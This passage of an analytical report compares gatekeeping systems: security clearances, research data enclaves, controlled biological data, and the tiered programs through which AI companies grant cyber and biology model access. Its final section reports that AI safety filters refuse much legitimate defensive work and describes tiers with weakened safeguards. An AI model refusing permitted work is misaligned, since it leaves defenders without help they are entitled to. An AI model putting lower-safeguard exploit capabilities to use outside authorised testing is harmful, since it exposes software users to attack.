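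DARPA chose and sponsored 19 companies, whose clearances were to last through September 2026. Their experience is some of the best evidence on whether needing a sponsor keeps newcomers out. If they could pass DCSA's vetting as soon as they had a sponsor, then the vetting hadn't been keeping them out. But DARPA picked companies that looked promising, and a random group of start-ups might have done worse, especially if many had foreign investors.

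The pilot's 19 companies were also a tiny share of DCSA's work, about half of one percent of the roughly 4,000 facility clearance packages it would have handled in 30 months at the rate Jones gives. To stay cleared afterwards, each company had to win a classified contract outside the pilot, and DARPA doesn't seem to have published how many did. If most did, a temporary sponsor may be enough to let newcomers win classified work on their own. If most didn't, their clearances would have lapsed and they would need a sponsor again.

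In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, previewed a similar plan to sponsor start-ups before they win major contracts and to hold their clearances for a fixed period of more than a year. A company would submit something like a product roadmap in a chosen field of technology, DIU would take it through the process, and DCSA would still make the final decision. DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026) quotes a senior DCSA official as saying that such companies were already being cleared five to six times faster, partly because the agency now does several checks at once.

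That official was describing favoured start-ups, and an unknown company could still have trouble becoming one. The broader effort behind the plan, the Bridge Program run by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), offers its services only to companies that DIU already works with, although DIU says it wants to extend them. Having DIU choose is better than leaving the choice to large contractors, because DIU has no product of its own to protect. But this still favours companies that officials know, which Carpenter's model predicts even for a gatekeeper with no favourites.

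In its strategic plan, DCSA (2026) promises faster decisions for everyone, with a target of finishing vetting within 14 days of receiving a package in 90% of cases. The 14 days start when the package arrives, so DCSA could meet the target without making it any easier to find a sponsor.

The sponsorship requirement keeps out some companies that could pass vetting. The evidence on how many is much weaker, because DCSA's figures don't include companies that never find a sponsor. Individuals have an easier time, since the employer that wants to hire them is also their sponsor.

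### Fewer clearances, and a shorter queue

The number of people with clearances reached 5.1 million in 2013. That year Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a huge collection of intelligence documents, and another contractor with a clearance shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Investigators had also been submitting incomplete or fraudulent background checks. By 2016 the total had fallen by about a fifth, to just over 4 million. *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain*, by the watchdog group POGO, says that these events led the government to cut the number.

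Access may have narrowed much less than the drop in the total suggests, although the drop looks like the sudden tightening that fear of blame would produce after a scandal. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) puts the number at 4.2 million in October 2019, of whom 2.9 million were using their clearance for access and 1.3 million were eligible but had no current access. An agency could withdraw eligibility from many people in the second group without stopping anyone's work or making it harder for a newcomer to qualify.

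The 2019 total seems to be the latest government-wide total officials have released. The Federation of American Scientists (2018), which tracks government secrecy, found that the official report had stopped giving separate totals for contractors and government employees, making it harder to see who gained or lost. The Performance Accountability Council's 2026 figures show the Defense Department's total rising, mostly because of hiring in the armed forces and federal law enforcement. That total includes people who have left but remain eligible, so it may overstate the growth.

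The queue for investigations changed even more, reaching about 725,000 cases in April 2018. It included both first-time applicants and people due for another check. The delay hurt newcomers more, because people who already had a clearance could usually keep working while they waited for the new check. The government then began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, whose first phase aimed to clear the backlog, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025).

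The queue had fallen to about 259,000 by September 2024. It reached a low of 98,000 in January 2026, then grew to more than 152,000 by mid-2026. The newer figures mostly leave out repeat checks, so a comparison with 2018 exaggerates the improvement somewhat.

Continuous vetting helped incumbents by replacing most of the repeat checks, and it should have helped newcomers by freeing investigators. But it also produces alerts about people already vetted, and investigating those takes time away from new applicants. Between April and June 2026, the number of cases in the queue that came from such alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000, which accounts for about a third of the queue's growth in those months.

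Waits have not fallen as much as the queue has. ExecutiveGov reported in 2020 that most Secret clearances for contractors took 89 days, down from 163. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives figures for the fastest 90% of cases in late 2025: 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret. If the two Secret figures use the same measure, as they probably do, most of the earlier improvement has disappeared. The mid-2026 averages of 197 and 243 days cover every case, including the slowest tenth, so they don't show that waits got longer after 2025.

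GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found serious reliability problems in the data on waiting times. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, GAO found that 86% of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate and a third of it was off by more than 20%. A real wait of 200 days could therefore be recorded as less than 160. It is still fairly clear that newcomers wait for months, and that the delay has shifted from investigation to adjudication, which now takes longer.

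### When one agency accepts another's decision

Since 2004, federal law has generally required agencies to accept clearances that other agencies have granted. If they did this reliably, a cleared person could change employers without another long wait. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA now takes up to two days to approve a move within the Defense Department. The council can't yet reliably measure moves between departments, where differences in agencies' standards matter most.

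Continuous vetting can also stall a move. Contractors told DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop someone from joining a new program, even while they are still doing trusted work elsewhere. Officials don't guarantee a date for resolving the alert. Doubleday's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far* describes a GAO survey of 45 agencies and 626 contractors that found them lukewarm about the reforms as a whole.

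Faster transfers mainly help people who already have clearances. They increase an uncleared applicant's disadvantage, since an employer may wait two days for a cleared applicant but six months or more for an uncleared one. But they also help new companies, because a start-up that has its facility clearance can hire cleared people from larger firms and begin classified work without waiting for its own staff to go through vetting.

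### What people can contest

William Greene was a senior executive at an engineering company that worked for the Navy. In 1953 the government withdrew his clearance because of alleged links to communists, relying partly on informants he could not question. His employer could not use him without a clearance, and he eventually became a draftsman at about a quarter of his former salary.

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because neither Congress nor the President had authorised officials to take away someone's livelihood without letting him confront his accusers. The Court did not decide whether Congress or the President could authorise this. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a chance to reply, a hearing and, with some exceptions, the right to cross-examine witnesses. Administrative judges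 still hear these cases. In 1995, President Clinton gave federal employees the right to be given reasons and to appeal within their agency.

The next major case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), limited outside review of clearance decisions. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because the job required one. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to three that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting whether someone might leak secrets was a job for the executive branch.

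*Egan* is still a serious obstacle. In April 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for complaints about disability discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the judges relied on *Egan*, although they treated it as limiting their review rather than removing their jurisdiction entirely.

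These procedures offer little to a company without a sponsor, because it has received no refusal to contest. Astafan and colleagues recommended creating an appeals process for facility clearances, but that would help only companies whose sponsors had already brought them to DCSA.

Formal criteria can also exclude whole groups. Eisenhower's 1953 order on federal employees listed "sexual perversion" as a security concern, and officials used it against gay people. One argument was that foreign spies could blackmail them. This argument was weaker for people who were openly gay, but in 1990 a federal appeals court still allowed the Defense Department to investigate gay applicants more closely than others. President Clinton's 1995 order barred discrimination by sexual orientation in clearance decisions. By then, the old criterion had long outlasted changes that weakened its main justification.

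### Clearances as punishment

Presidents can revoke access as well as grant it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. A March order revoked access for 15 more people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented government whistleblowers. Other orders that spring suspended clearances at law firms whose clients or work had angered the President.

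There is no sign that contractors or other incumbents asked for these removals, so capture doesn't explain them. They don't look like ordinary caution either, because the orders named people and firms directly, whereas officials normally examine a person's conduct against the 13 guidelines. Incumbents had seemed secure because vetting rarely removed them, but their security depended partly on presidents leaving individual cases to the agencies.

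Judges in Washington blocked the orders against four firms: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) also blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance. It found that he would probably win on several claims and that the government was using summary revocation to penalise lawyers for representing its opponents. This is consistent with *Egan*, since a court can forbid punishment without deciding how risky someone is. AP's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025) reports that the ruling applied only to Zaid, not to the 14 other people on the list. The government could still try to revoke his clearance for another reason through the normal process.

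The government appealed both sets of rulings. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer argued that courts can't review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason for it. The examples included race, religion and a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reports that the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the orders were meant to punish the firms and violated much of the Bill of Rights. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

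The law-firm orders also affected companies that had done nothing to attract the President's attention. They required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. A contractor worried about its own standing could hire a different firm, and a small company that depended on one agency for sponsorship would have even more reason to do so.

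## Research data enclaves: can access widen without losing control?

In a research data enclave, researchers analyse confidential records inside a controlled setting, and staff check the results before anything leaves. This requires less trust than a security clearance, which relies heavily on the holder not to repeat the secrets they have read. These controls have allowed American and British enclaves to widen access over three decades. But well-funded researchers have found the enclaves easiest to use, and access still depends on agencies having enough staff to process applications.

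### One application, five checks

Statistical agencies often organise these controls under the Five Safes, a framework that British statisticians developed in the early 2000s. It covers projects, people, data, settings and outputs. An economist studying how far workers' pay falls after a factory closes might apply to the US Census Bureau for records that link employees to their employers.

The SAP Portal's *SAP Standard Review Criteria* require her project to have a statistical purpose. She can estimate average losses, but a tax inspector couldn't use the same process to find people who under-reported their pay. The law on Census records also requires her work to benefit the Bureau's programs, so she might offer to document errors in how the records track factories that change owners.

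The researcher then passes a background check, completes training and swears to protect the data for life. If she breaks the oath, she faces the same penalties as a Census employee. The Census Bureau gives her only the files she justified in her proposal, with codes in place of names. She works in a secure room with cameras and a Census employee on site, and the records stay on the Bureau's servers.

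Staff check her outputs because even averages can expose someone. Suppose she wants to publish that 50 laid-off workers earned an average of $40,000 the next year, and that the 49 who stayed in the county averaged $39,000. The first group earned $2,000,000 in total and the second $1,911,000, so anyone could subtract and learn that the worker who moved away earned $89,000. A reviewer would have to hold back one of the averages.

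Strong controls on settings and outputs can partly make up for knowing less about the people. Suppose one researcher in 1,000 would try to take records out. Without these controls, a list of 1,000 people would lead to one leak on average. If the controls stopped 95% of attempts, a list of 20,000 would lead to the same number. This assumes that people who join later are as trustworthy as the first.

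### From one site to 37

In 1982 the Census Bureau set up a unit to work with outside researchers, who had to travel to its headquarters near Washington. The first centre elsewhere opened in 1994, according to the Census Bureau's *Boston*. Gray (2020) counts six more openings between 1998 and 2004, eight in the following decade and 15 from 2015 to 2020. The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* put the total at 37 in February 2026.

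This growth came from opening more centres, not from loosening the criteria. When Wisconsin got the twentieth centre in 2015, about 700 researchers were working on more than 200 projects across the network (Census Bureau, 2015). An economist in Wisconsin could have qualified the year before, but would have had to travel to another state to use the data. New centres therefore mostly helped people whom the cost of travel had deterred.

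Outside money paid for much of the expansion. The National Science Foundation (NSF) usually gave a new centre about $300,000 to start, and groups of universities shared the running costs. The NSF also wanted to spread centres around the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one. If the leading economics departments had captured the process, Stanford probably wouldn't have waited so long.

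Universities that help pay for a centre usually get free access for their own staff, while outsiders pay about $15,000 to $20,000 a year. Working from home has made access easier, but it helps existing users most. The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* requires researchers to start their first project in a centre, and an administrator must inspect their home workspace by video at least once a year. As of April 2025, six partner agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, did not allow remote work.

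### What a nearby centre changed

Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, used the staggered openings as a natural experiment. They followed 10,060 economists who did empirical work at American institutions between 1990 and 2019, and compared those who gained a centre at their own university with similar economists who had none. In simplified form, their model was:

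*output* = *a* + *b* × *centre* + *researcher* + *tier and year* + *error*

The variable *centre* is 0 until an economist's university has a centre and 1 afterwards, so *b* is the effect of local access. The *researcher* term controls for lasting differences between people, such as talent, and the *tier and year* term controls for trends shared by universities of similar standing.

| Papers per economist per year | Average | Added by a local centre | Increase |
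|---|---|---|---|
| Using the confidential data | 0.005 | 0.006 | 116–118% |
| In leading journals | 0.126 | 0.023 | 18% |

In a department with 30 such economists, a centre would add about one paper using the data every six years, and about four papers in leading journals over the same period. So most of the extra papers in leading journals can't have used the data directly.

Nagaraj and Tranchero think economists learned new questions and methods from colleagues who used the centre. When they left out everyone who had published with the data, the effects shrank by only 21 to 25%. The gains appeared only among economists who cited research based on the data or had colleagues who used it. This fits their explanation, but economists who cite more of this research may be more active anyway.

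The evidence that nearby access improved research is fairly convincing, although the size of the indirect effect is less certain. The gains are unlikely to reflect universities that were already improving, because their economists had not been pulling ahead before the centres opened, and theorists, who had little use for the data, did not gain. The results also held without the people who had won the grants to open the centres.

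Researchers benefited more if they were close to a centre or had funding. Use of the data fell by more than half over the first 50 miles from a centre, and one administrator said that an hour's commute was enough to stop someone from ever applying. Researchers with grants could hire an assistant, get the assistant approved and send them to the centre instead. The extra use more than five miles from the host university came mainly from economists with outside funding.

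*The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) identifies 589 papers that used the confidential microdata between 1991 and 2019. Their share of economics papers rose from 0.21% to 1.27%. In 59% of them, at least one author had already published in a top-five journal, compared with 38% of other papers. The gap between institutions was smaller. Authors from top-ten departments appeared on 42% of the papers using the data and 35% of the others, so the paper overstates this gap when it describes use as predominantly limited to established researchers at prestigious institutions.

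Nagaraj and Tranchero also estimated that spending $100,000 on a centre shared by several universities produced about three extra papers in leading journals, compared with about half a paper from the same amount in NSF grants. The estimate leaves out the privacy risk, which would have to be part of any decision to build more centres.

### One form for sixteen agencies

Data centres made it easier to reach the records, but researchers still had to go through each agency's own application process, and approval by one agency often didn't count at another. In the Evidence Act of 2018, Congress required the statistical agencies to adopt a common process, and a shared portal opened in December 2022.

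The White House budget office's guidance, *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (Young, 2022), gives an agency 12 weeks to decide on an application for its own data, or 24 weeks if the application involves several agencies. A refused applicant receives written reasons and can appeal to three senior officials at the same agency, who must reach consensus to overturn the refusal. The consensus requirement makes it easier to refuse access than to grant it, as with the American lists of foreign buyers.

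The SAP Portal also publishes a record of each application. An entry from April 2026, for example, shows a request to use census and survey records for 60 months at centres including Stanford and Duke. Outsiders can therefore see, before the agency decides, which data someone has requested, although the portal names the researchers only if the agency approves their project.

NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 1,191 applications since the process launched. In 2025, decisions took an average of 53 days for requests for one agency's data and 129 days for requests involving several agencies, within the limits of 84 and 168 days. These times don't include background checks and data agreements. By September 2024, agencies had approved 76% of applications, according to FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods.

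As with export licences, the approval rate probably makes access look easier than it is, because the portal's figures leave out withdrawn applications. An application also counts as withdrawn if the applicant doesn't respond within six months of an agency asking for changes.

In 2025, four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application window or withdrew data:

- The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing applications in March because it was short of staff.
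- The tax service's statistics division didn't open its yearly application window. A hiring freeze had also left researchers it approved in 2024 unable to start.
- The agency that runs the national drug-use survey paused reviews in June, and planned to resume in January 2026.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended all but six of its datasets in July and cancelled most of the projects using the others. The six it kept had attracted about 80% of its applications.

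These agencies lacked the people to process applications, and the common process could not make up for that. None of them had decided that researchers had become less trustworthy. When an agency misses a deadline without an extension, the portal's managers notify a senior official there and the White House budget office, but the law gives researchers no way to end the delay. In 2025 the budget office responded with guidance on how to announce a pause and report on it.

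The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that the statistical agencies had substantially fewer staff than in early 2025, although several had started hiring again. *One Front Door, Years in the Making* (Garnier, 2026) reports that a new portal opened in June 2026. The portal may make applying easier, but each agency still needs staff to read the applications.

### Approving the person once

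Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 separates approval of the researcher from approval of the project. To be accredited, a researcher must have a relevant degree or equivalent experience, take a training course and sign a declaration. Accreditation lasts five years, so a researcher who starts a second project in that time needs approval only for the project. The enclave must also be accredited.

Oversight of access is also more independent in the UK than in the United States, where each agency decides on access to its own data and hears the appeals. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) describes a panel that independently oversees the accreditation of researchers, projects and enclaves, under criteria that Parliament approved in 2018.

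About 6,000 accredited researchers had access to the secure service of the UK's national statistics office in 2023, according to ADR UK's *The future of the ONS Secure Research Service* (2023). This figure is not comparable with the 700 researchers in the American centres in 2015, because an accredited person may have no current project.

The statistics office, ONS, reports that in the year to September 2026 researchers waited a median of 17 working days after approval to get their data. The mean was 33, so a minority waited much longer. The American figures cover the time up to approval, so comparing them with these can't show which country is faster.

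OpenSAFELY, which a team led by the University of Oxford launched in 2020 to study COVID-19, controls the setting more tightly. Researchers write their analysis using dummy data. The system then runs their code on family doctors' records, on the computers of the companies that already store those records for the health service. Researchers don't see individual patients' records, and staff check the results before release. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenSAFELY as an example of limiting the risk of identifying patients while keeping the data useful.

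This method reduces how much the gatekeeper has to trust each researcher. A public log of the code they run also lets outsiders look for misuse. The method works best when the records have a standard format and the researcher can specify the analysis in advance. It is harder to use for messy records that someone needs to read, or for exploring data without a clear question.

### Closing the door to whole countries

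The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has long let approved scientists download much of its genetic data to their own institutions. Its committees control who gets access. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide, that scientists complain of arbitrary decisions, and that appealing is difficult or impossible.

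In April 2025 the NIH narrowed eligibility for its controlled-access data by barring institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The ban depends on where an institution is, regardless of a researcher's citizenship or record, so a Chinese citizen at an American university can still apply.

The American government worried that hostile states could exploit large collections of genetic and health data. The NIH had little control over the data after it approved scientists for access, because they could copy it. An enclave would have reduced that problem, but it wouldn't satisfy officials who also want to deny rival countries the research findings.

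An earlier restriction was narrower and easier to reverse. In 2008, geneticists led by Nils Homer showed that someone who had a person's DNA could tell from a study's pooled statistics alone whether that person was in the study. The NIH moved such statistics from public websites to controlled access, then made most of them public again in 2018 after deciding that the risk was low for most studies. That took ten years, but officials could weigh new evidence about a specific technical risk, whereas evidence about individual researchers can't lift a ban on their whole country.

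### When the gatekeeper is the one being studied

A statistical agency usually has little to lose from what an economist finds in its data, but a social media company may lose customers or face new laws if researchers find that its product does harm. AI companies that decide who may test their models have a similar conflict of interest.

Facebook tried to solve this problem in 2018 with Social Science One, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A Cambridge University psychologist had used an app to collect data on up to 87 million users, then passed it to a political consultancy. Facebook's rules forbade him to pass it on, but he already had the data.

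Under the new arrangement, independent academics chose the researchers, charitable foundations paid for the work, and Facebook had no right to approve findings before publication. But Facebook still controlled the data, and it took so long to release it that the funders threatened to withdraw in 2019. Facebook released the main dataset in 2020, with random noise added to protect users. In 2021 researchers learned that the data left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company couldn't identify. The omission undermined studies already under way.

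Facebook said this was an error, and it may well have been. The arrangement made the eligibility list independent of Facebook but let the company control what data the researchers on it received. Outside researchers found the error only because the figures didn't match others that Facebook had published.

Researchers who used Twitter data had even less protection. In 2021 the company began giving approved academics free access to as many as 10 million posts a month. It withdrew the free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and reportedly offered large-scale access for $42,000 a month or more. The company may have been seeking money rather than trying to avoid criticism, but most academics still lost their access.

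The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern risks to society, such as harm to children or elections. A national regulator decides whether they qualify and, if they do, orders the platform to provide the data.

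The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to accept the changes, so the platform can object without controlling who studies it.

The law took effect in 2022, but researchers couldn't apply for non-public data until the detailed rules came into force in October 2025. The first enforcement results concerned a related duty to let researchers study publicly visible posts. That October, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too difficult. In December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. These cases show that regulators are willing to enforce access, but they don't test the vetting system for non-public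 data.

### What let access widen

Wider access was tolerable because officials controlled where researchers worked and which results they could take out. A Census official who approves an unfamiliar economist can still block the release of a harmful table, whereas someone who licenses a pathogen laboratory has fewer chances to prevent an accident. The worst outcome is also less severe than an epidemic, though a leaked tax record can seriously hurt a person or a firm.

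That control doesn't explain why access widened when it did, since the Census Bureau already had an enclave in 1982. Money and demand from universities explain more. The network's growth up to 2015 came before the Evidence Act, so the Act can't have caused it. The Bureau also had a reason to admit researchers, because the law required their projects to improve its work. That requirement weakens the usual bias towards refusal, though it may exclude valuable research that does nothing for the Bureau.

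It is harder to judge whether the agencies kept control. There seems to be no public case of a researcher using a Census centre to expose someone's records. But the common portal's published figures cover applications, decisions and waiting times, not breaches, and a leak of a few records might never become known. The record is encouraging, but would be more convincing if agencies published every breach, including minor ones such as an unauthorised person entering the room.

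### Could dangerous biological data go the same way?

Bloomfield and colleagues propose using enclaves for data that could help AI models design more dangerous viruses. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and the model did badly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when some of the same researchers later trained it further on such genomes. Leaving data out therefore helps only as long as nobody else can train the model on it.

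Their proposal sorts new data into five levels. Most biological data would stay unrestricted. The top two levels would require an enclave and cover data on traits such as how easily a human virus spreads or escapes immunity. The highest level would be for data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature. Officials would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because fast sharing matters most then.

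An independent board would write the rules, because the NIH funds many of the scientists it would oversee. Researchers would get guaranteed deadlines and could appeal to a separate body, which the American statistical agencies don't offer. The rules would cover private companies as well as government grantees. Public money would help build the enclave, which could spare small laboratories some of the fixed costs that led others to stop working on listed pathogens.

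The output check is the hardest part to copy. A reviewer can examine a table of average earnings in an afternoon, but can't read a trained AI model to see what it has learned about viruses. Under the proposal, researchers therefore couldn't take away models trained on the most hazardous data. They could still use one inside the enclave, but the enclave would need enough computing power to train it, and staff would have to check its outputs for as long as anyone used it.

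## Restricted AI models: lists run by the companies that sell them

AI companies that restrict their models earn money from the people they admit, which gives them a different conflict of interest from social media companies. Their lists have widened quickly. Anthropic went from about 50 chosen partners in April 2026 to open applications in October. But some tiers allow far more than others, and established firms can enter the most useful tiers more easily. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many applicants it turns away.

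### Why the companies restricted access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

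Defenders can fix software flaws using the same abilities that attackers would use to exploit them. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it wanted defenders to start repairing important software before then.

The public can use a version of the technology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, including automated filters, called classifiers, that block risky requests. Joining the list therefore mostly changes which requests the filters block.

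The filters also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI had just delayed its next model, Astra, because testing showed that the model had reached critical hacking abilities.

### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic itself picked the first members of Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Google was among the 11 even though it builds competing models, so Anthropic's main aim was probably not to keep rivals out. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which would have covered much of the members'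 early use.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A town's water company serves too few people to meet that standard, but a small nonprofit could meet it if enough people relied on its code.

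Anthropic did not name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* identified two of them, Netskope and Rubrik, through its own sources. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

Anthropic said in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the 200 members would have been 0.1% of it.

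In August, Anthropic began offering results from Claude Mythos 5 to people who couldn't use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model, and that someone who receives only a suggested repair can do much less harm. Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and return a list of flaws and fixes. Security vendors would build the model into their own products on similar terms. OpenSAFELY protects medical records in much the same way. But Anthropic's arrangement also gives approved vendors something to sell that unapproved competitors lack.

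Then, on 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) combined Glasswing with an older program for security professionals. That program, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, had covered only the less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. The new version has three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating attacks and analysing malicious software.
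- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and the development of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.
- Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls.

Price, another barrier to access, also fell. After the free credits, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, or 68% less.

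### OpenAI's wider gate and shallower tiers

OpenAI let individuals apply earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations. In April the company added tiers and a model trained to refuse defensive work less often. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI wanted to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

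The organisations OpenAI chose to name were mostly large. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17, eight of them banks or investment firms. Five of the 17 were also among Anthropic's 11 named partners. Being well known may help an organisation get access from both companies, though a company announcing a new program would probably name its most famous members first. OpenAI's first grants of free credits went to more specialised security firms, such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits.

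In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced techniques, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue members therefore get little more help with this kind of work than the public does. OpenAI designed the test around requests that models usually refuse, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

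Blue members have also lost ground as new models have come out. The table simplifies OpenAI's current rules.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
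| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Needs a further approval |

Suppose OpenAI approved an independent researcher for Blue in August. She is still on the list and has broken no rule, but on the newest models she now gets the same safeguards as everyone else. She can't apply for Red, which is for organisations, although OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception. OpenAI may have decided that the newer models are too capable for Blue's lighter vetting. A count of approved users would not show that her access to the best models had narrowed. Anthropic, by contrast, has so far added its newest Mythos model to every tier.

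OpenAI's entry criteria are also vaguer, and a small company could read them and still not know whether it qualified. *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for businesses, requires a complete and accurate application and willingness to answer further questions. Under the current rules, OpenAI also considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

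### Biology is opening more slowly

Both companies run similar programs for biology. In April, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences research. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that only business customers in the United States could apply at first, and they needed secure systems and a legitimate project of clear public benefit. OpenAI opened the program to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

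Independent biologists seem unable to get access to restricted models. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Anthropic's public Fable models block professional biology questions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. Scientists can now apply to that program too.

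The extra caution would make sense if the companies feared biological accidents more than hacking, since a software maker can at least repair a flaw after an attack.

### Three applicants

The table applies the current rules of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to three example applicants: an independent researcher who looks for flaws, a testing firm with six employees, and a large bank's red team, the staff who attack the bank's own systems to find weaknesses.

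| | Independent researcher | Small testing firm | Bank's red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Defense | Red Team | Red Team, or Specialized for the most critical systems |
| Main evidence | Photo ID and a description of the work | A professional credential, or a year in business, two certified testers and recent client work | Proof of a security program, details of the team and evidence of its skill |
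| Target time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | Two weeks, currently longer; none for Specialized |
| Users allowed | One | 75 | 75, or 25 for Specialized |

The researcher gets in most easily. She needs a paid personal plan and may have to take a live selfie to match her ID. When the new tiers launched, Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) described eligible researchers as people with a record of reporting flaws. The current instructions don't require such a record from individuals, so the rule may have loosened.

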